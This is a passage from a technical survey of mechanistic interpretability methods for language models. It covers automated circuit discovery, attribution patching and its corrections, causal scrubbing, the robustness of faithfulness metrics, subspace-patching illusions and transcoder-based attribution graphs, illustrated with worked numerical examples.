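| Circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
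| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

At the higher threshold, ACDC returned a circuit very similar to the one found by hand. But both circuits have a negative logit difference, meaning that on average they give a wrong name a higher logit than the right one, so a circuit can closely match the one found by hand and still not do the task.

Conmy and colleagues compared methods across a range of thresholds. At each threshold, they measured the share of the hand-found circuit that a method recovered and the share of other connections that it wrongly included. They summarized the results as an area under a curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. With the KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.98 on docstrings, 0.87 on the indirect-object task and 0.85 on Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15"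 with a later year. With each task's own metric instead, the docstring score hardly changed, but the other two fell to 0.59 and 0.46.

The paper's best-known result comes from the Greater-Than task. ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 connections, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. But that circuit has 262 connections as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, so the run recovered only about a quarter of them. The run also used a single threshold and the task's own metric, for which the AUC was 0.46.

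On the indirect-object task, an ACDC run with threshold τ = 0.0575 kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had reported, but missed the negative name movers. With τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 connections, including some from the negative name movers, but it also kept heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. When ACDC was instead set to keep the logit difference high, it missed the negative name movers at every threshold. This is expected, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's logit increases the difference.

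The reference circuits are uncertain. Conmy and colleagues listed 1,041 connections for the indirect-object circuit, partly by joining every head in one class to every head in the next, although nobody had tested every pair. Their reference circuits were more certain for two tiny transformers whose weights a compiler, Tracr, had produced from known programs. ACDC recovered these circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zero, but when it used activations from corrupted inputs, its AUC was only 0.68 for one program and 0.20 for the other.

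### Estimating every patch at once

ACDC automates the experiments but still runs the model once for each connection it tests. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project he began at Anthropic, proposed estimating the results from gradients instead. Let L be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let a be an activation. A first-order Taylor expansion treats L as a straight line around the clean value:

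L(a_corrupted) ≈ L(a_clean) + (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

The estimated effect of the patch is the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient of the metric, measured on the clean prompt. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply the activations. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, supplies the gradient for every activation in the model, so these three passes cover all components.

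Setting the toy car detector's wheel input to 0 on the bicycle photograph has an estimated effect of (0 − 2) × 5 = −10, while the true change is −8.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to connections and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). It needs no extra passes because a component's input is the sum of what its connections carry, so the gradient is the same for every connection into that input. Suppose an earlier head outputs (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient at a later head's query input is (3, −1). The output changes by (−1, 2), so the estimated effect of corrupting the connection is −1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = −5.

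EAP ranks connections by the absolute size of their scores and keeps as many of the top-ranked ones as the researcher wants, so it keeps connections that hurt performance as well as those that help. In the indirect-object task, connections from name movers mostly had negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference. Connections from negative name movers mostly had positive scores.

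Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the indirect-object, docstring and Greater-Than tasks, again by how well each method recovered the hand-found circuits. EAP had the higher AUC on two of the three. This surprised them, because ACDC measures the effects that EAP only estimates, and the estimates were poor. On the docstring task, EAP's scores accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects of patching and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Inaccurate estimates can still recover a circuit if they rank its connections above the rest. On the docstring task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections worked better than EAP alone.

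### Saturation

A gradient describes the response to a very small change, while patching can make a large one. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, shows how far apart the two can be. Its gradient is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). Suppose a patch moves x from 6 to −6:

true change = σ(−6) − σ(6) = 0.0025 − 0.9975 = −0.995

estimate = (−6 − 6) × 0.9975 × 0.0025 ≈ −0.03

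The sigmoid is nearly flat, or saturated, at 6, so the estimate misses about 97 per cent of the change. When x starts on the steep part of the curve, the estimate is too large. If x moves from 0 to −6, the estimate is −6 × 0.25 = −1.5, three times the true change of about −0.5.

If only one key changes, the attention its position gets is a sigmoid function of that position's score s. It equals e^s / (e^s + R), or σ(s − ln R), where R is the sum of the other exponentials. When a head gives one token 99.75 per cent of its attention, s − ln R is about 6, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. Attribution patching would therefore estimate almost no effect from replacing that token's key, although the replacement could redirect the head completely. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important components that attribution patching ranked too low were queries and keys whose replacement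 greatly changed the attention.

The gradient approximation fails on the OR gate for the same reason. When both inputs are on, a small change in either one doesn't affect the output, so both gradients are zero.

### Recomputing attention and separating paths

Kramár and colleagues corrected the estimate for queries and keys by calculating the softmax exactly. They insert the corrupted query or key, compute the new attention proportions, and use the gradient only for the computation that follows. If the metric in the example above rises by 5 for each unit of attention, the corrected estimate is −0.995 × 5, or about −5, compared with −0.15 from the ordinary method. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

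They also addressed an error that arises when effects cancel, as when later layers erase an earlier component's output. Suppose a component adds 10 to the metric directly but causes a later layer to subtract 9, so its true total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, ten times too small. A modest error on one path can therefore make the component look unimportant.

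Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, blocking the subtracting layer gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten layers gives 0.1. The combined estimate is (10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 1. It matches the true effect exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but the component no longer drops out of the ranking. GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer.

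With both repairs, the method is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using the estimates to decide which components to patch first. Patching reveals when a component was ranked too high, so the more serious error is to rank an important component so low that it never gets patched. Ordinary attribution patching found the important components with less computation than every alternative they tried, and the repairs reduced the number it missed. Averaging over many prompts also reduced cancellation, so they recommend GradDrop mainly for single pairs of prompts. To check for components the method still misses, they patch random groups of the low-ranked components together and calculate a statistical limit on how large an effect could remain hidden among them.

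These tests compare each estimate with the effect of actually patching the component, so even a perfect estimate would be distorted by self-repair. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that GradDrop may partly offset it by blocking the layers that compensate.

### Averaging gradients along the way

Hanna and colleagues approached saturation differently, with a technique called integrated gradients. Instead of using the gradient only at the clean prompt, they blend the clean and corrupted token embeddings in several proportions and average the gradients from each blend. If z and z′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, the score of the connection from u to v is

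(u_corrupted − u_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂v at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

where k runs from 1 to m, and v stands for the input of the later component. They used m = 5, which makes the method, EAP-IG, up to five times as slow as EAP.

Taking five steps from −6 to 6 directly on the sigmoid's input gives the points −3.6, −1.2, 1.2, 3.6 and 6. The average gradient at these points is 0.082, so the estimate is −12 × 0.082 = −0.98, close to the true value of −0.995. The match may be less close in a real model, because blending the embeddings doesn't move each activation along a straight line.

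The blends also make it possible to use the KL divergence. EAP can't use it because the intact model's divergence from itself is 0, the minimum, so the gradient is zero for every connection.

Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance on clean prompts and 0 is its performance on corrupted ones. For comparison, they built circuits from the true effect of patching each connection separately.

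| Task | Example prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "… John gave a bottle of milk to" | EAP and EAP-IG level off at about 0.6; true patching exceeds 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Both pass 0.8 but trail true patching in circuits of up to 500 connections |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
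| Capitals | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP fails completely below 1,000 connections |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" | With 2,000 connections, EAP-IG with KL reaches about 1 and EAP about 0.5 |

EAP failed on verb agreement partly because, unlike the other methods, it did not give a high score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which is essential for faithfulness on this task. Many of the heads EAP selected also had no selected inputs. These heads received only corrupted information, so Hanna and colleagues removed them, which left the circuits empty at 100 and 200 connections.

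EAP-IG's scores correlated better than EAP's with the true effects of patching, at above 0.8 on every task, but its total error was not consistently lower. Its ranking agreed better than EAP's with that of true patching only among roughly the top 50 connections. Apparently that was enough to include the connections that mattered most.

These results also cast doubt on judging a method by its overlap with a known circuit. The circuits for capitals and categories shared 58 per cent of the components that appear in either. The categories circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't account for the difference.

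### A common benchmark

Each of these comparisons used its own tasks and measures. Mueller and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) as a shared test. One of its two leaderboards ranks methods for finding circuits, and the other ranks methods for finding where a model represents particular variables. Researchers can develop methods on public test data, but the rankings use a private set, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

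For the circuit leaderboard, entrants submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for each component. The benchmark measures faithfulness at each size and takes the area under the resulting curve, so a method can't win by doing well at one lucky threshold, as ACDC did on Greater-Than. Measuring faithfulness also doesn't require a circuit found by hand.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Participants were particularly successful at finding circuits when they combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. The success of filtering suggests that some of the remaining error comes from noisy scores as well as from approximating patches with gradients.

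*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the approximation, which also accounts for how the gradient itself changes. The standard second-order Taylor term would not be enough for a patch as large as the one in the sigmoid example. It improves the estimate from −0.03 to only about −0.21, because the curve is almost flat around 6.

### What a ranked connection leaves unexplained

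Unlike reading weights, these methods don't require researchers to interpret a model's components first. They apply equally to attention heads and to MLP layers full of polysemantic neurons, and they can identify parts of a model that researchers would not have thought to examine. Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The component with the most incoming connections was an MLP layer at the word "is". That word does not indicate Dave's gender, so information from the name evidently passed through that position on its way to the answer.

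ACDC did not show what the components did, so the researchers examined where the heads attended and ran further path-patching experiments. Conmy and colleagues also leave interpretation to the user once the search has finished.

In InceptionV1, a connection between two neurons was a weight, and its sign and position in the grid helped to explain the computation. A connection between two heads in GPT-2 small carries 768 numbers. The connection's score is a single number for how much replacing those values would change the metric, given the chosen prompts and corruption. A high score for the connection from an S-inhibition head to a name mover's queries would show that important information passes between them, but not that the information is mostly about position. Wang and colleagues learned that only from further experiments.

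## What patching and ablation results can establish

Wang and colleagues had to design a separate experiment for each guess about what the heads in the indirect-object circuit do. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues at Redwood Research, proposes a general test for such guesses.

### Testing a whole explanation at once

In causal scrubbing, a researcher first writes down a hypothesis about which part of the model computes what. An algorithm then replaces every activation that, under this hypothesis, could change without affecting the result.

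Suppose a network takes three numbers and reports whether the first or the second exceeds 3. The hypothesis says that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second and component D combines their answers, while component C does nothing useful. On the input (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis permits replacements such as these:

- A may take its activation from any input whose first number also exceeds 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
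- C may take its activation from any input at all.

The algorithm works back from the output, choosing the other inputs at random, and makes all the permitted replacements in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. The replacement values come from real inputs because the hypothesis is only that C carries no relevant information, not that the network would still work if C output zero.

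A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the test to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. On text ending in tokens after which induction often helps, feeding the two induction heads unrelated text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213. In the simple account of induction, these heads take their queries and values from the token embeddings and their keys from the previous-token head. Making every replacement this account permits recovered only 35 per cent of the difference, for a loss of about 0.194.

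The researchers then loosened and refined the account. The table gives the percentage recovered when they tested the claims about queries, keys and values separately and then together.

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds all first-layer heads, using their average attention to the current or previous token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
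| Also lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Runs the previous-token head and the heads that attend to repeats of the current token unchanged | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Goes back to the third account, but treats the repeat-attending heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The researchers preferred the last account to the one that recovered 91 per cent because the last account is more specific. An account in which everything is relevant would allow no replacements, so it would recover 100 per cent without explaining anything.

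Elhage and colleagues' evidence from the signs of the weights is compatible with the 35 per cent figure, because it shows that their induction heads match and copy tokens but does not show that the heads use little else.

A hypothesis can get a high causal scrubbing score and still be wrong or incomplete. If two properties always occur together in the data, they permit the same replacements, so causal scrubbing can't distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out components that lower the correct answer's logit, such as the negative name movers.

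Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote in a later review that these negative results were part of why the group gave up interpretability research. He thinks nobody has explained any model beyond a toy very faithfully. Another commenter replied that explanations of tiny models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, kept a less demanding version of the test. This version checks whether a chosen set of paths accounts for a behaviour, without requiring an explanation of each component.

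### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Most work on circuits reports a faithfulness score. The published score for the indirect-object circuit was 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) remeasured the circuit while changing details of the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
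|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Insert values from a corrupted prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its connections and token positions, so the test that best fits their hypothesis ablates connections at specific positions. On that test, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

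The circuit matches the full model on average, but often not on a particular sentence. Averaging the logit differences before calculating the percentage can hide this. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both total 5, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent. But it recovers 75 per cent on the first prompt and 200 per cent on the second, which average 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of per cent on some prompts, which can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero. Even among the middle half of prompts, scores differed by up to 50 percentage points.

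Other circuits have scored just as far from 100 per cent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70m with 3.48 times the full model's logit difference, and one in a Gemma model with 0.07 times.

The sensitivity arises partly because the choice of ablation changes the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token to an attention head. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's values with those from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. Setting the values to zero removes the position information and breaks the program.

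This also explains why Conmy and colleagues' algorithm recovered the circuits of such compiled models poorly when it used corrupted prompts, a result that had counted against automated search. Their reference circuits, however, contained the connections needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference, all three search algorithms they tried recovered the circuits perfectly.

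They therefore advise choosing the ablation to suit the question. Zero ablation is appropriate when the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation when it should include only the choice of the right name.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

A score of 87 per cent also needs a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, derived three strict tests from the idea of a perfect circuit:

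- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the examples.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Examples on which the circuit beats the model |
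|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass | Identical by design |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 10% |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |

The docstring entry is unclear because the circuit is classified as minimal in the paper's main results, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's connections stand out from random ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

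A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test detects no discrepancy, so passing is easier with a small dataset. The induction dataset had 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real failure.

The circuits for the Greater-Than and indirect-object tasks were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. But for both tasks, corrupting the circuit hurt performance more than corrupting the entire model, so a large drop in performance after removing a circuit is not enough to show that the circuit is a good one.

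The induction circuit's success is compatible with the 35 per cent from causal scrubbing. Shi and colleagues tested whether a set of connections matters, while causal scrubbing also tested claims about what the connections carry, and researchers can be wrong about how the parts of a circuit work even when they have identified the right ones.

### Patching a direction that the model doesn't use

A head or MLP layer can represent many things at once, so researchers also patch single directions within its activations. If u and u′ are the activations on two inputs and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

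u + ((u′ − u) · v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction the model doesn't use. Their toy network has one input x and three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Only unit 3 transmits the input to the output. Unit 1 carries the input but doesn't affect the output, and unit 2 can affect the output but is inactive for every input. If we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between units 1 and 2, the difference (u′ − u) · v is 4/√2, so the patch adds 2 to both of those units.

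| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Halfway between units 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch makes the network behave exactly as if x were 5. Unit 1 carries the information and unit 2 affects the output, but only the patch connects them. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

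Makelov and colleagues expect misleading results from subspace patching to be common in MLP layers. These layers have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many directions in their activations have no effect on their output, and some of these will vary with the property of interest. In GPT-2 small, gradient descent found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although the layer plays a negligible part in the indirect-object circuit. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that the model does use for the same information, and confirmed its role with further experiments.

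To detect the illusion, they remove the part of v that the output weights map to zero and repeat the patch. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that unit 3 fails this check even though unit 3 is the right answer. Removing that part changes unit 3's direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along the new direction raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect.

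The same arithmetic gives two fifths for the halfway direction, so the check counts more heavily against the right answer than against the wrong one. This is true only if the shortened direction is left at less than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the whole effect for both directions, so the check flags neither. In this toy network, neither version of the check can identify unit 3.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the suspect MLP directions produced the predicted name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. They routinely see much higher rates in their own work, including about 85 per cent in one study, and regard the low figure as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the change in logit difference, which can be large even when the model's answer stays the same. The objection weakens the claim that the problem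 is common in real models, but the toy network still shows that a perfectly successful patch can mislead.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

The same mathematics applies to editing facts. Meng and colleagues had supported their claim about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts by changing the weights W of one MLP layer. Their edit has the form

W_new = W + abᵀ

Adding the rank-one matrix abᵀ to a layer's weight matrix W adds (b · h)a to the layer's output for an input h. If b matches the activations for "Eiffel Tower" and a raises the logit of "Rome", the model will give Rome as the tower's location, regardless of what W previously contained about it.

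Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to an edit of this kind. They use this to explain why such edits work even in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored, as Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* A successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but it doesn't confirm that the unedited model looked the fact up there. Causal tracing could still be right about where recall happens, but it needs other evidence. Makelov and colleagues also cite evidence that editing a fact often fails to change what the model says about logically related facts.

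### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only explanation that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several incompatible explanations passed the same standard tests in small networks.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows how a network can contain more than one faithful circuit. Suppose a network copies its input by computing x − x + x, with one unit for each term. Three of the eight possible subsets of units still output x when the other units are set to zero: the first unit alone, the third alone, and all three together. Each single-unit circuit is perfectly faithful and has nothing to remove, but the two have no unit in common. A researcher who found only one of them would report a correct circuit, but would be wrong to call it the only one.

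### Zeroing the wrong numbers

All these inferences assume that the code performs the intended intervention. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a codebase that did not. Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins them into a list of 768, multiplies the list by the output matrix W_O and returns 768 new numbers. The faulty code set 64 of the returned numbers to zero, after W_O had already mixed the heads together.

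Suppose two heads produce 3 and 1, and W_O returns their sum and difference, (4, 2). Removing the first head should give (1, −1). Zeroing the first number that W_O returns gives (0, 2) instead, and the 2 still contains output from both heads.

Huang compared the two methods on a task in which GPT-2 small sees four words, then the first three again, and has to predict the fourth. The effects of the 144 heads under the faulty method correlated at only 0.057 with their effects under the correct one, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. The mistake is easy to make, but Huang documents it in only one codebase and doesn't estimate how many published results it affects.

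The paper also proposes controls for correct ablations. Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the examples and measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

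These heads might matter for every task, so Huang also measured their effect on arithmetic. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, so accuracy could not fall, but log-probability could. The chosen heads affected copying more than arithmetic by 0.139, and 7.8 per cent of random sets showed a gap at least as large. In a larger run, the gap shrank to 0.056, and the share of random sets that matched or exceeded it rose to 27.4 per cent. The ablations therefore support the claim that the five heads matter for copying, but not that they matter specifically for copying. Such controls also do not prevent self-repair.

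### Which of these problems affect reading weights

Reading weights doesn't require choosing a replacement value. In the compiled transformer, the connection that carries positions is visible in the weights, regardless of which ablation would reveal it. Reading the weights also exposes the illusion in the toy network, because unit 2 has an incoming weight of zero and can never fire. The weights would help less in a real MLP layer, where a direction may be inactive only on the prompts the researcher chose.

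In the network that computes x − x + x, a reader can see all three routes in the weights and has no reason to mistake one for the whole mechanism. Anyone reading a transformer's weights has to leave something out to shorten the description, which makes that mistake possible again. Deciding what to leave out requires a measure of importance, which usually comes from running the model on a set of texts. The simple account of induction, for example, left out paths that only such an experiment showed to be important.

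If two properties always occur together in a dataset, neither the examples that activate a neuron most strongly nor causal scrubbing on that data can show which property the neuron detects. The neuron's incoming weights sometimes can, provided the reader already knows what the earlier neurons detect.

Editing weights is not necessarily a better test than patching activations. *Zoom In* proposed predicting the result of an edit, which is informative if the prediction is based on a reading of the weights and made before the edit. But an edit chosen because it produces the desired answer, like the one that changes where a model says the Eiffel Tower is, would succeed even if the reading were wrong.

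Errors in code affect both kinds of evidence. The faulty norm calculation in the two-layer transformer distorted a result that came entirely from weights, and the faulty ablation distorted Huang's ranking of heads. Before each experiment, Huang now runs automatic checks on a small model to confirm that the code zeroes the chosen head's numbers and leaves every other head's unchanged.

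## Attribution graphs between learned features, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who patched and ablated language models mostly described attention heads and left the MLP layers unexplained, because few MLP neurons have a meaning people can name. Sparse autoencoders provide nameable features before and after an MLP layer. But each feature usually combines many neurons, so tracing how a feature before the layer affects one after it means following all those neurons through their nonlinearities.

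Sparse feature circuits (Marks et al., 2024) avoid tracing connections through neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) say that this kind of approach combines interventions with gradient-based approximations, and they criticize it because each connection holds only for the input on which it was measured. Patching on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the MLP layer, but not whether English surnames would also activate it. Averaging over many texts gives a general figure, but that figure no longer explains any single text.

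### Replacing the MLP layer

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider network trained to produce the same output from the same input while keeping most of its units at zero:

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimizes the squared difference from the real layer's output, plus a penalty on the activations z. Each unit, or feature, has an encoder vector e (its row of W_enc) that determines when it fires and a decoder vector d (its column of W_dec) that it adds to the residual stream when it fires.

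A feature j in a later transcoder computes e_j · x, where x is the residual stream. If an earlier feature i has activation z_i, then x includes the term z_i d_i. Ignoring normalization, the contribution of i to the input of j is therefore

z_i × (d_i · e_j)

The activation z_i depends on the text, while d_i · e_j is the same for every text. Their product has the same form as the toy car detector's weight times activation, with learned features in place of neurons.

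Suppose a later feature for surnames has the encoder vector (1, −1, 2). An earlier feature for Polish surnames has the decoder vector (1, 0, 1), and one for English surnames has (0, −1, 0.5).

| Earlier feature | Fixed weight | Contribution on "Kowalski" | Contribution on "Hawkins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish surnames | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0 × 3 = 0 |
| English surnames | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 5 × 2 = 10 |

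Patching the model only on "Kowalski" reveals the 12 but nothing about English names. We can learn about those from the fixed weight of 2, without a second text.

Weights can also help name the features. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix shows how strongly each token would excite it directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

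Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they could interpret features without reading any text that activated them. For one feature in the ninth layer, they traced the largest contributions on a text they could not see and found features for semicolons, years, opening brackets and surnames. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly did include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The method still used activations to choose which contributions to follow, but the examples could not have influenced the guess because the researchers saw them only afterwards.

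A transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces. In the Greater-Than task, a few transcoder features recovered most of GPT-2 small's performance and did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

### A graph for one prompt

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to a whole model. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature often reappears in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path consisted of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The team instead trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This collapsed the Copenhagen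 features into features in layer 1.

The cross-layer version makes the graph easier to read but also changes its causal structure. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer version doesn't show it.

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. When it replaced all the MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of test prompts. (These were prompts that the original completed correctly, but with less than 80 per cent confidence.)

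To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the substitute's attention patterns and normalization factors at the original model's values and add back the transcoder's errors. If an MLP layer outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.5, 1.2), the difference, (0.5, −0.2), becomes an error node. Error nodes affect later features, but the graph doesn't show what produces them. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

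The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are input tokens, active features, error nodes and possible outputs. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the source's activation. The weight w adds up the direct route through the residual stream and every route through the frozen attention heads. For example, a source with activation 2 might have a direct weight of 3 and a weight of 4 through a head that gives its position a proportion of 0.5. The edge is then 2 × (3 + 0.5 × 4) = 10. The 3 and the 4 come from the weights of the model and the transcoder, but the 2 and the 0.5 come from the prompt. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input, before its threshold applies.

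The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and discard the least influential. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. In the graph for one acronym, keeping 55 nodes instead of 236 lowered the completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors, from 0.87 to 0.70.

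A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that can be traced back to the input tokens. Errors compound along the path, so if error nodes supply a fifth of the input at each of two steps, only 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) of the influence traces back to the tokens. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement before pruning. With per-layer transcoders, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37.

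### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

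The researchers labelled the features in the graph and grouped those with similar roles by hand. One path ran from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to features that promote saying "Austin". Another ran from "capital" features through features for saying a capital and joined the first at "Austin". The graph also contained shortcuts, so the two-step route wasn't the only one.

They fixed the groups first, then tested these claims on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, the model gave completions that were not capitals. Finally, they took the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the "Texas" features, and the model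 answered "Sacramento".

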